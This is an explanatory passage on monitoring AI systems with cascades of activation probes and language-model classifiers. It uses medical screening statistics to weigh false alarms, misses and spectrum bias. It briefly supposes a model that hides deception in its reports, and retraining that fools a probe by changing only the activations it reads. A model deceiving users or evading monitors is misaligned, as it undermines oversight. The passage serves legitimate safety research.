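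Probes trained on the same model's activations with similar examples probably make many of the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all 20 fire together or not at all, and the five-probe rule wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, about 20 times as many as the auditor expects. Two positive results would raise a 1% prior to 77% if the probes' errors were independent, but only to 15%, the same as a single positive result, if the probes always agreed.

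Medical researchers therefore try to combine tests that work in different ways. In *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013) give the example of culturing a microbe and detecting its genetic material. Both tests depend on the organism being in the sample, so their results may be correlated, and ignoring that correlation can give wrong estimates of their accuracy. They recommend combining tests based on different biology, such as one for the microbe and one for the patient's antibodies.

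Some evidence suggests that the same approach works for language models. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with separate language-model classifiers on attempts to extract weapons information. The probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. These results concern single exchanges with users, so auditors would still have to check whether probes and text-based tests make different mistakes about whole models.

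## How the two tests combine in a cascade

In the running example, the probe flags 50,085 of a million conversations, and only 90 of those have the condition. Suppose a second test examines every flagged conversation, and that it confirms 80% of those that have the condition and wrongly confirms 1% of those that don't.

| | Condition | No condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
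| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 49,995 | 50,085 |
| Confirmed by the second test | 72 | 500 | 572 |

Of the 572 confirmed conversations, 12.6% have the condition, about 70 times the share among those the probe flagged. The cascade is less sensitive than the probe alone, catching 72 of the 100 real cases instead of 90.

### Multiplying the rates

Both tests have to be positive for the cascade to be positive, so their rates multiply. Write s₁ and f₁ for the probe's sensitivity and false positive rate, and s₂ and f₂ for the second test's rates among the conversations that the probe flagged. Then

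overall sensitivity = s₁ × s₂

overall false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

The cascade's sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and its false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%. The likelihood ratios also multiply. The probe's is 18 and the second test's is 80, so the cascade's is 1,440, which turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into 1,440 to 9,999, a probability of 12.6%.

The gain is smaller when the condition is more common and the tests are less accurate. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools that look for security holes, gives the example of a scorer with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate, followed by a judge with 85% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. At a base rate of 5%, the share of flagged findings that are correct rises from 14% after the scorer to 57% after the judge.

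The second test cannot recover a case that the first one missed. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that an insensitive first test makes the whole sequence insensitive, however sensitive the second test is. Even with a perfect second test, the cascade in the running example would catch only 90 of the 100 cases.

Developers therefore have a reason to set the probe's threshold low. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a false positive rate of 20% to 40% could be reasonable for a first filter whose flags only trigger further analysis. But with a lower threshold, the second test has to examine more conversations and rule out more false positives. If lowering the threshold raised the probe's sensitivity to 97% and its false positive rate to 20%, the second test would have to examine about 200,000 conversations. With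 the same error rates as before, it would flag 78 real cases and 2,000 false ones, and the predictive value would drop to 3.7%.

Running the causal analysis first would give the same 572 positives, because a conversation must still test positive on both tests, but the analysis would run a million times instead of 50,085. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tests for tropical diseases, likewise argues that a costly second laboratory test may be acceptable because only people with a positive first result need it.

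### Shared mistakes

If the second test wrongly confirms 10% of the probe's false flags, rather than the 1% assumed in the calculation, about 5,000 false cases remain and the predictive value is 1.4%.

A developer could easily overlook this, because the second test might still have a false positive rate of 1% across all harmless conversations, or about 9,999 errors in the 999,900. If half of those errors fall among the conversations the probe also got wrong, the rate is 10% there and about 0.5% everywhere else. The correlation between the two tests' results on harmless conversations would be only 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical results. To find the rate that matters for the cascade, the developer has to run the second test on a sample of the probe's false flags.

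*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, gives the general formula. Each overall rate is the product of the two tests' separate rates plus the covariance of their results, a measure of how much the results vary together. In this case, the false positive rate is 0.0005 + 0.0045, or 0.5%, and the covariance accounts for 90% of it.

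Shared errors affect sensitivity much less than they affect the number of false positives. Suppose the second test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% across all conversations. Depending on how its results overlap with the probe's, the cascade would catch between 70 and 80 of the 100 real cases, while the number of harmless conversations it wrongly confirmed could range from 0 to 9,999. Because the cascade loses every case that either test misses, it catches more cases when the tests miss the same ones than when they miss different ones.

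Requiring two positive results can miss cases when the tests detect different things. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* describes two coronavirus tests, one for the virus's genetic material and one for antibodies. Antibodies can take weeks to develop, and by then the virus may be gone, so doctors who required both results to be positive would miss many people who had been infected. A cascade could miss hidden deception in the same way if the probe detected the model's internal state and the second test looked for evidence in the text, where there might be none.

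Two tests that read the same activations can make the same mistake. When a model helps a user write a novel about a con artist, it represents deception as it writes the con artist's lines, and the probe flags them. A tool that translated the same activations into sentences would probably mention deception as well. Ablating the probe's direction might make the con artist more honest, which would confirm that the representation affects the text. All three results would be correct about the representation, yet the model isn't deceiving the user. Causal analysis can correct the probe's mistake only if the analysts also test whether the model is misleading the user.

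Shared training labels can have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on part of the data they had used for their language-model classifiers, with labels from a separate classifier. A gap in that data could affect every stage. On attempts to extract weapons information, the probe's scores had a relatively low correlation with a classifier's. This is evidence about which attempts both stages would miss, but it provides little evidence about which harmless conversations both would flag.

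*Agentic Security* describes a judge that sometimes copies the first stage's errors. The more often it copies, the lower its likelihood ratio, and a judge that always copies adds nothing. In the running example, copying one in eleven of the probe's false flags would raise the second test's error rate on those flags from 1% to 10%. The review recommends a second stage that uses a different company's model or a different kind of evidence. It treats two prompts to the same model as a single detector with an added delay.

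### Which conversations to send on

The arithmetic so far is for a cascade in which every conversation with a high probe score goes to the second test, and that test's result is final. A developer could instead set two thresholds on the probe score. They would clear conversations below the lower threshold, treat those above the upper one as confirmed, and run the second test only on those in between. Fanshawe and colleagues list a medical version of this rule, called "believe the extreme".

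To compare the two, suppose that 40 of the 90 real cases and 500 of the 49,995 false ones score above the upper threshold.

| Rule | Real cases confirmed | False cases confirmed | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send on all high scores | 72 | 500 | 12.6% |
| Send on only uncertain scores | 80 | 995 | 7.4% |

Sending only the uncertain scores to the second test prevents it from wrongly clearing 40 real cases, but also from correcting 500 of the probe's false alarms. In a summary of their study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues note that such a cascade can tolerate many false alarms from the probe only if most of them fall in the uncertain range. A keyword that gives harmless conversations very high scores would cause false alarms that the second test never checks.

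A third option is to combine the two scores for the conversations sent on to the classifier. Anthropic's production system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's, using the scores before the sigmoid. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the total is 1.3. If the probe gives 1 instead, the total is −0.35. With a threshold of 0, the system would block the first exchange and allow the second, although the classifier gave both the same score.

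Averaging the two tests' scores uses more information than a yes or no from each, so it can help when the tests make different mistakes. But it also uses the probe's score twice, once to select the case for the second stage and again in the final decision. Every false alarm that reaches the second stage has a high probe score, so the classifier's score has to be low enough to offset it.

McKenzie and colleagues compared several of these options. They sent the inputs with the highest, lowest or middle scores on the first test to a second model, then used the average of the two scores, the larger score or the second model's score alone. Sending the middle-scoring inputs and averaging worked most consistently, but they would not recommend selecting the middle-scoring inputs in a deployed system.

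Sending on the middle scores wouldn't carry over to the running example, where the median conversation is plainly harmless. Scores near the median were the doubtful ones in their test sets because half of the cases had the condition. A developer who sent the middle 40% of conversations by score to the second model would have it read 400,000 conversations containing at most 10 of the 100 real cases, because the other 90 are in the top 5%.

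### Anthropic's production cascade

In the weapons safeguard that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a linear probe scores every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its response. Exchanges that score high go to a second stage, where a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier reads them.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored real exchanges without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the second test, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

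Those two figures also indicate how often both stages make the same mistake. Only about 0.9% of the exchanges that the probe sent on would have ended in a refusal. Nearly all the exchanges sent on were presumably harmless, so even if every refusal was wrong, the system confirmed only about 0.9% of the probe's false flags. This is close to the 1% in the running example and far from 10%. In screening for harmful requests, at least, a second stage can apparently clear almost everything that a probe wrongly flags. The trial didn't measure how many harmful requests the system missed.

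The saving in computation was about 40-fold compared with running a single classifier on every exchange. Taking the cost of Anthropic's previous system as 100, the researchers report these costs:

| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier on every exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

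Part of the saving came from a newer, better-optimised classifier, which cut compute to a third before the researchers added a first stage. In the cascade of two language models, the small model read all the traffic and used about 77% of the compute. The larger model read 10% of the traffic and used the rest, about 6.4 units. A probe can replace the small model and uses almost no compute. If the larger model then read only 5.5% of the traffic, it would use about 3.5 units, which matches the total reported for the final system.

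The final system refused slightly more traffic than the other two. Testers who tried to defeat it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single classifier. These counts are too small to show which is safer, but they give no sign that the final system, which uses less compute, is less safe.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage detects the topic of the content. In one version, this stage checks only whether the content is about biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then examines any content that is.

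### Two experimental cascades

In the Google DeepMind study, Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds to separate clear cases, which the probe classified, from uncertain ones, which went to a Gemini model with a written prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

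The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Past a certain point, the measured error rose again as more cases were sent to Gemini. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost.

In McKenzie and colleagues' study of high-stakes conversations, the second stage was also a language model, either prompted or fine-tuned for the task. Using a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on just the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain worked about as well as using it on all of them.

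Averaging the probe's scores with those of a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters improved the results, even though that model was less accurate than the probe. This suggests that the two made different mistakes. Combining the probe with a prompted model of the same size gave much worse results than the probe alone. Adding the probe to the best monitor, Llama 3.3 70B, reduced the compute needed but didn't improve on that monitor's best performance.

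The researchers also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand. In one, a user had collected a food delivery through emergency exit doors and wondered whether this was very wrong. The probe rated it high-stakes, but changed its rating when they removed the word "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the score of a serious request. A language model that reads the whole message could probably clear the food delivery, but it would never receive the serious request if the probe passed on only high-scoring messages.

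Two features of the test data probably make these cascades look better than they are. First, GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test conversations, so the probe may partly have learned what GPT-4o considers high stakes. GPT-4o's agreement with human reviewers was 86.7%, compared with 77.6% among the reviewers themselves, so its labels were reasonable but the concept is vague. Second, the researchers discarded conversations that GPT-4o found ambiguous, which in real use are the ones most likely to need a second test.

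### When a second stage adds nothing

*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, October 2026) is less encouraging. It covers programs that choose from a fixed list of options to decide, for example, whether to pay an invoice or which department should handle a request. None of the systems used probes or monitored for safety. A small model answered first, and if its confidence was too low, a second model's answer replaced it.

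Their main comparison includes 28 cascades that end in one of two strong models. None was significantly more accurate than its better stage alone. The largest gain was 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 2.8. Only pairs of weaker models produced clear gains. One such pair gained 5.3 points but reached only 73.8%, on a test where Gemma-4-31B alone scored 94.2%.

Some cascades did save money. One sent 30% of its decisions to Gemma-4-31B and matched that model's accuracy at 37% of its cost.

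Rafe and Das explain the pattern with a simple identity:

cascade accuracy = first model's accuracy + share sent on × second model's advantage on those cases

In one cascade, the first model's accuracy was 86.3%. It passed 25% of its decisions to a second model, which was 25.6 points more accurate on them, so the cascade's accuracy was 86.3 + (0.25 × 25.6) = 92.7%. A cascade is more accurate than the second model alone only if the first model is more accurate than the second on the decisions the first one keeps. A small model is rarely more accurate than a much stronger one, even on easy cases.

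This doesn't contradict the arithmetic of screening, because accuracy is a poor measure when the condition is rare. In a million conversations, the cascade in the running example makes 528 errors (28 misses and 500 false alarms), while a monitor that never flagged anything would make only 100. The benchmark also replaced the first model's answer, whereas Anthropic's system and the most consistent version in the high-stakes study averaged the scores. Those two could therefore benefit from a first stage that was weaker but made different mistakes.

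Given the identity, developers can judge whether a second stage is worth its cost by measuring whether it outperforms the probe on the conversations that the probe sends on. An overall accuracy figure can't establish that. If the main benefit is a lower bill, the developer should also compare the cascade with the second model alone to find out how many more cases the cascade misses.

### A different probe at each stage

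Developers usually think of probes as a first filter, but some researchers have proposed adding a second probe later in the cascade. The first would take little compute and catch nearly every real case. The second would help the language model that reviews the flags, for example by scoring each sentence for deception. In the invented backup case, the reviewer would receive a far higher score for "The backup is complete" than for the rest of the report.

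The reviewer may give too much weight to a probe's score. A conversation reaches the reviewer only if one probe has already scored it highly, so a high score from a similar probe adds little new evidence. One remedy is to tell the reviewer only which sentences score above or below the conversation's average. Another is to train the reviewer to account for the overlap between the two probes.

Researchers can judge the first probe by its sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate, but should judge the second by how much it improves the reviewer's decisions. Suppose the second probe's sentence scores raised the reviewer's sensitivity on flagged conversations from 80% to 90%, but also led it to confirm 3% of the false flags instead of 1%. The cascade would catch 81 real cases instead of 72, but its predictive value would fall from 12.6% to 5.1%.

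### Causal analysis as a later stage

None of these cascades ends in causal analysis. Anthropic's classifier can stop a reply while the model is writing it, but a second stage of causal experiments that took hours could only inform what the developer does afterwards, such as investigating the model or postponing a release. The experiments would also produce a set of results to interpret, rather than a single score that could be averaged with the probe's.

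If each analysis took eight hours, examining all 50,085 flags in the running example would take about 400,000 hours, or 200 people working for a year, which is too much work to be practical. Having a language model screen the probe's flags first would leave 572 cases, which two or three people could analyze in a year. Suppose the analysts confirmed 80% of the real cases and wrongly confirmed 10% of the others. They would confirm about 58 real cases and 50 false ones, a positive predictive value of 54%, and the whole cascade would catch 58% of all real cases.

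This three-stage design suits harmful requests, but a reviewer can usually recognise those from the text, so they hardly need causal analysis. If a condition leaves no trace in the text, the second-stage language model would tend to discard the cases the analysts were looking for. The developer could instead send the analysts a random sample of the probe's flags, but only one flag in 557 would be a real case, so they would spend about 4,500 hours for each real case they examined.

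## The costs of false alarms and misses, and where to set the thresholds

Whether 4,500 hours is too much to spend on finding one real case depends on how much harm the case would do if missed. A missed request for help with a cyberattack might lead to a break-in. A missed disposition to deceive can do more damage, because the same model keeps talking to everyone else. Developers must weigh these harms against the burden of false alarms, which grows as a case moves through the cascade.

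| Stage | What a false alarm costs | Closest medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The probe flags a conversation | Computing power for the second test | A repeat scan |
| Analysts examine it | Their time and the user's privacy | Anxiety, biopsies and further tests |
| The developer acts on the result | A refused user, a delayed release or needless retraining | Unnecessary treatment |

When the first stage raises a false alarm, a language model rereads a harmless conversation and the user never notices. If people did the rereading instead, they would open 49,995 harmless private conversations in the running example, some of them presumably about illnesses or marriages. The users bear that loss of privacy, so a developer budgeting for the analysts' hours can easily leave it out.

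Acting on a false alarm does even more harm. A refused user may be a security engineer asking how a past break-in worked. Retraining a model that was behaving well takes compute and might make it worse. If the developer retrains the model until the probe stops flagging it, the training may change only the activations that the probe reads.

### What false alarms do to patients

False alarms add up over repeated screening. According to *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, 56.3% of women who have a digital mammogram every year get at least one false-positive recall within ten years. Screening every two years lowers this to 38.1%.

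Researchers disagree about how long the anxiety lasts. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* contrasts European studies, which found long-term effects, with an American study that found only a brief rise in anxiety. The European studies used a questionnaire designed for breast screening, while the American study used a short general test of anxiety, which may explain the difference. In *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*, Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015) followed 272 Danish women for three years after doctors had ruled out cancer. The effects faded with time, and women who had waited months for the all-clear scored no worse on the breast-screening questionnaire than women who got it at the recall visit.

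A false alarm can also lead to a later miss. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes an analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings in which 77% of women returned after a correct negative result, but only 61% returned after a false positive that called for an early repeat examination. Other data in the review show a smaller drop, about 3%. But the women who stayed away after a false positive had more than three times the odds of a cancer appearing between screenings.

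Follow-up tests can also cause harm. An unusual electrocardiogram may lead to a stress test, and then to doctors threading a tube into the heart and finding nothing wrong. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, most of 991 American physicians said they had seen such a chain of tests harm patients without finding anything important.

### Loose first, strict last

The first threshold can be loose because the second test can clear false flags but can't recover missed cases. A false alarm at the last stage leads directly to a refused user or a delayed release.

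Suppose that missing a case is as bad as wrongly refusing 1,000 users, and that one wrong refusal is as bad as 1,000 rereadings by the second test. Loosening the probe's threshold, so that its sensitivity rises from 90% to 97% and its false positive rate from 5% to 20%, would catch 5.6 more cases by the end of the cascade, which is as good as avoiding 5,600 wrong refusals. It would also add about 1,500 wrong refusals and 150,000 rereadings, which together are as bad as 1,650 wrong refusals, so the looser threshold is clearly better. Acting on every flag without a second test would be worse than the original cascade. It would catch 18 more cases, which is as good as avoiding 18,000 wrong refusals, but it would add about 49,500 wrong refusals.

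This calculation assumes that the second test works equally well however many false flags it receives, which is reasonable if a language model does the test but doubtful if people do.

### Alarm fatigue

Hospital monitors trigger an alarm when a patient's heartbeat, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded 2,558,760 alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Specialists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 correct alarms for one dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

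Alarm fatigue means that staff stop noticing or responding to alarms because so many are irrelevant. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died at a prestigious American hospital in 2010 after several alarms for a slow heartbeat. Nobody on the unit remembered hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to test whether unneeded alarms slow nurses' responses. On the general ward, 99% of alarms about a patient's condition needed no action. Nurses took an estimated 7.7 minutes to respond to a potentially critical alarm when the patient had set off fewer than 30 unneeded alarms in the previous two hours, and 15.6 minutes when the patient had set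 off 80 or more. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, so alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation.

Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports on a larger study at the same hospital, in which only 50 of 11,745 alarms (0.4%) needed action and the median response took 10.4 minutes. But according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, nurses reached the patients who needed action in under a minute on average. They apparently used what they knew about each child to decide which alarms were urgent, so some of the slow responses may have been good judgement.

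Analysts reviewing a probe's flags would know much less about each case, and only 0.18% of the flags would be correct. If the looser threshold reduced the analysts' sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the cascade would catch 68 cases instead of the original 72, even though the probe would be more sensitive.

### Fifty analyses a day

The number of causal analyses a developer can run is also limited. Suppose the million conversations in the running example are one day's traffic, and the developer can run 50 analyses a day. If each analysis takes eight hours, that requires about 50 full-time analysts. The developer can then escalate at most 50 in a million conversations, or 0.005%, to causal analysis, even if a looser threshold would otherwise be better.

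If the analysts drew 50 of the day's 50,085 flags at random, they would find a real case about once every 11 days. They should find far more by taking the 50 highest scores, which would include about 15 real cases if the probe's scores for real and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width. A random 50 of the 572 conversations that a second test also flagged would include about six.

The figure of 15 depends on the extreme ends of the two curves, where developers have the least data. One user's long novel about a con artist could also fill most of the 50 places. *Beyond predictive metrics* simulates a hospital programme to prevent readmissions that takes the two patients at highest risk each day and skips anyone already selected. Analysts could similarly take only one conversation per user. They could also give ten of the 50 places to randomly chosen flags, to see what lower-scoring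 ones look like. Under the bell-curve assumption, they would then miss only one or two more real cases a day.

With a fixed budget, a better probe makes each analysis more likely to find something but doesn't reduce the workload. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models for choosing which patients to help, with AUROCs of 0.854 and 0.728. Staff saw about the same number of patients with either model, but with the better one they saw far more of those who would otherwise have been readmitted.

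The limit on capacity can sometimes be raised. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, consider a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care when only three beds are free. The shortage reduces the model's benefit. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of that benefit but makes each false positive more harmful. A developer could likewise take researchers off other work to investigate exceptionally high scores, but should set a higher threshold for doing so.

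### Net benefit

A budget determines how many cases analysts can examine, but not whether acting on the results does more good than harm. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a measure for this:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of cases tested, and p is the probability of the condition at which acting becomes worthwhile. At that probability, the expected gain from acting (p times the benefit of acting on a real case) equals the expected loss (1 − p times the harm done by acting on a harmless one). So one false positive cancels p/(1 − p) of a true positive. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer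 as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The table applies the formula to the running example. Net benefit is in true positives per million conversations, and doing nothing scores 0.

| p | False alarms as bad as one miss | Act on the probe alone | Act on the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 85 | 72 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 40 | 71 |
| 1% | 99 | −415 | 67 |
| 10% | 9 | −5,465 | 16 |
| 20% | 4 | −12,409 | −53 |

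Acting on the probe alone beats doing nothing only if p is below 0.18%, and acting on the cascade only if p is below 12.6%. These limits are the two positive predictive values, because acting on a test's flags is worthwhile only when the fraction of flags that are correct exceeds p.

The cascade is the best of these options for any p between 0.036% and 12.6%. Below 0.036%, where a miss is worse than about 2,750 false alarms, the developer should act on every probe flag. Below about 0.001%, they should act on every conversation, flagged or not.

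Measures of accuracy can favor a different choice. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) contrasts net benefit with the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index is higher for the probe alone (0.85) than for the cascade (0.72). But choosing by the index amounts to setting p equal to the base rate, here 0.01%, which treats a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. Few developers would knowingly use that ratio to decide when to refuse users.

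*A Just Standard* describes a study that compared two ways of looking for unexpected abnormalities in research scans from 1,000 healthy volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health database. When a radiologist read every scan, 179 people had findings, 21 of them serious. When radiographers, who operate the scanners, chose which scans the radiologist would read, 18 people had confirmed findings, 5 of them serious. Compared with having the radiologist read every scan, the two-step method avoided 145 false alarms but missed 16 serious diagnoses. It has the higher net benefit only if a missed diagnosis is less than about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

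Net benefit can also include the burden of testing. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests asking how many people one would put through a perfect test to find one case. Suppose a developer would run at most 2,000 perfect causal analyses to find one real case, given the analysts' time and the loss of users' privacy. Each analysis then subtracts 1/2,000 of a true positive from the net benefit, and analysing all 50,085 flags subtracts 25. At a p of 1%, the cascade's net benefit falls from 67 to 42. If the developer would run at most 500, it falls to −33, and the analysis isn't worth doing.

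### The weights in the Gemini study

Developers rarely publish how they weigh false alarms against misses, but Kramár and colleagues did for their probes that detect cyberattack requests. They set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They wanted almost no flags on ordinary prompts but accepted occasional flags on the harmless security questions.

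The false positive rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate, but one miss still counts more than one false alarm because attacks are much rarer than ordinary prompts. If 100 prompts in a million are attacks, one miss raises the miss rate by 1 percentage point, while one false alarm raises the false positive rate by only 0.0001 points. After weighting, one miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms, so p is about 0.1%.

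An earlier version of the metric gave misses a weight of 1, so that one miss counted as much as about 200 false alarms at the same base rate. The researchers dropped it because the probes missed too many attacks. For the probe they selected, the change reduced misses on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%. In a million such prompts with 100 attacks, the probe would catch eight more attacks and raise 4,900 more false alarms, or about 600 for each additional attack caught. That ratio is acceptable under the new weights but was too high under the old ones.

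The low weight on look-alikes can be misleading in the same way. If look-alikes made up 1% of harmless traffic, one false alarm on a look-alike would count four times as much as one on an ordinary prompt, despite the smaller weight. This weight affected only the test scores, because the data used to set thresholds contained no look-alikes. Look-alike prompts often come from defenders or students, and a probe that wrongly flags one of their questions will probably flag the next.

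Counting one miss as equal to 1,000 false alarms may be reasonable for routine hacking requests, but 1,000 looks far too low for a request that could help someone kill thousands of people. With the weights Kramár and colleagues used, this number rises as requests become rarer, to about 100,000 at one in a million, regardless of how harmful they are. A developer can instead choose H, the number of false alarms one miss is worth for a given harm, and derive the weights from it. The weight on the miss rate, divided by the weight on the false positive rate, should be H × r/(1 − r), where r is the base rate. If a miss is worth a million false alarms and the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the miss rate should get 100 times the weight of the false positive rate, rather than the one-tenth that Kramár and colleagues gave it.

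### When the harm is extreme

This method may break down for catastrophes such as a pandemic started with a model's help. Suppose missing one such request were as bad as wrongly refusing a billion users. With the running example's error rates, the developer should then close the service by refusing every conversation if more than about one in 100 million were such a request. If only one in ten trillion were, the developer shouldn't act even on a confirmed result. Nobody knows the true rate, or whether a billion is the right figure. An average over many conversations is also a poor guide when a single miss could do irreversible harm.

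One reply is that the developer can't avoid weighing false alarms against misses. Vickers and colleagues point out in their guide that a test can't inform a decision until someone has chosen a threshold probability. A developer who blocks replies above a certain score has in effect chosen how many false alarms a miss is worth, even if nobody wrote the number down. The guide recommends a test if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences, so people only have to agree on that range.

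That works well for ordinary misuse. In the running example, the cascade is best if a miss is anywhere from 7 to 2,750 times as bad as a false alarm. If the base rate might be ten times lower than assumed, the cascade is still best at both base rates when that ratio is between about 70 and 2,750. Catastrophic harms have ratios far above that range, and for them the formula mainly helps to show the assumptions behind a given threshold.

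For those harms, finding a milder response is probably more useful than refining the estimate of harm. Withholding one answer while a second model checks the request is much less disruptive than banning the user, so weaker evidence can justify it. A developer could also set the highest miss rate they will tolerate for catastrophic requests, then reduce false alarms as far as that limit allows. The limit still implies a value for H, but the developer can measure the miss rate on test requests without knowing how often real ones will occur.

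## Spectrum bias: why accuracy measured on one set of cases fails on another

A miss rate measured on test requests is a poor guide to deployment unless real requests are about as easy to catch. A well-known example from medicine is the blood test for colorectal cancer that measures a protein called carcinoembryonic antigen. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett report in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* that 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer had raised levels, while healthy people and people with various other conditions had much lower ones, so the test looked promising for diagnosis and perhaps for screening. Later studies included patients with earlier colorectal cancers and patients with other cancers or bowel disorders that doctors might mistake for it. The test did so much worse in these studies that doctors stopped using it to find cancer and kept it only for following patients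 already diagnosed.

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, used this test as one of two examples to explain why so many tests prove worthless after promising early results. They found that one cause was studies that included too narrow a range of people, both with and without the disease. Later researchers called this problem spectrum bias, the error that comes from measuring a test on a mix of cases unlike the mix it will be used on.

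Spectrum bias usually makes a test look more accurate than it is. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, explain that a study overestimates sensitivity if its patients are sicker than those in ordinary practice, and overestimates specificity if its comparison group is healthier. Both are likely when researchers recruit the two groups separately. Researchers build most test sets for probes this way, with one collection of clearly harmful or deceptive texts and another of clearly harmless ones.

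### Mix and base rate

Spectrum bias is different from a change in the base rate. If the condition becomes rarer but the cases look the same, sensitivity and specificity stay the same and only the predictive value falls. Spectrum bias arises when the cases themselves look different, whether or not the base rate has changed. In machine learning, the term "distribution shift" covers both problems, because it means any difference between the data used to build or test a classifier and the data it is later applied to.

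Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, use a simulation to show how a test's accuracy depends on the mix of cases. Each simulated person has a true value of a trait such as blood sugar, and has the disease if the value is 7 or more. The test measures the trait with some error, so most of the people it misclassifies have true values close to 7. In one population the values form a single bell curve. In another they form two clusters, one of sick people and one of healthy people, as might happen if researchers took patients from a hospital and a comparison group from the community. When 20% of people in each population are sick, the test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% in the first, compared with 98% and 99% in the second, because fewer people in the second have values near the cutoff.

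In practice the mix and the base rate often change together. When Usher-Smith and colleagues made the disease rarer by shifting the whole bell curve down, sensitivity fell because the people who were still sick were closer to the cutoff. The earlier mammogram example used the same sensitivity for women who had found a lump as for women in general, although a tumour large enough to feel is probably easier to see on a scan.

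The combined effect can be large. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor who reads two reports on a test for bacterial infection. In the first, which compared patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. In the second, which tested the general population, they were 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients with cold-like symptoms have a bacterial infection, 78% of positive results would be correct using the first report's figures, but only 50% using the second's. Correcting for the base rate is therefore not enough if the error rates were measured on a different kind of patient.

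### Bias or ordinary variation

Researchers disagree about whether to call this a bias. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", because they think a test naturally performs differently in different groups. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* adds that an estimate from a narrow group is valid for that group. In its example, magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured breast implants appeared 14 times as accurate in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without them. The result from women with symptoms may be good for deciding which of them to scan, but it would mislead anyone planning to screen women without symptoms.

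Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, define a spectrum effect as any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups. They call it a bias if it also changes the likelihood ratios, and with them the probability of disease after a test. In data on cervical smears from 1,781 women, they found that age, the study setting and the result of a test for human papillomavirus all affected sensitivity or specificity, but not all of these factors changed the likelihood ratios.

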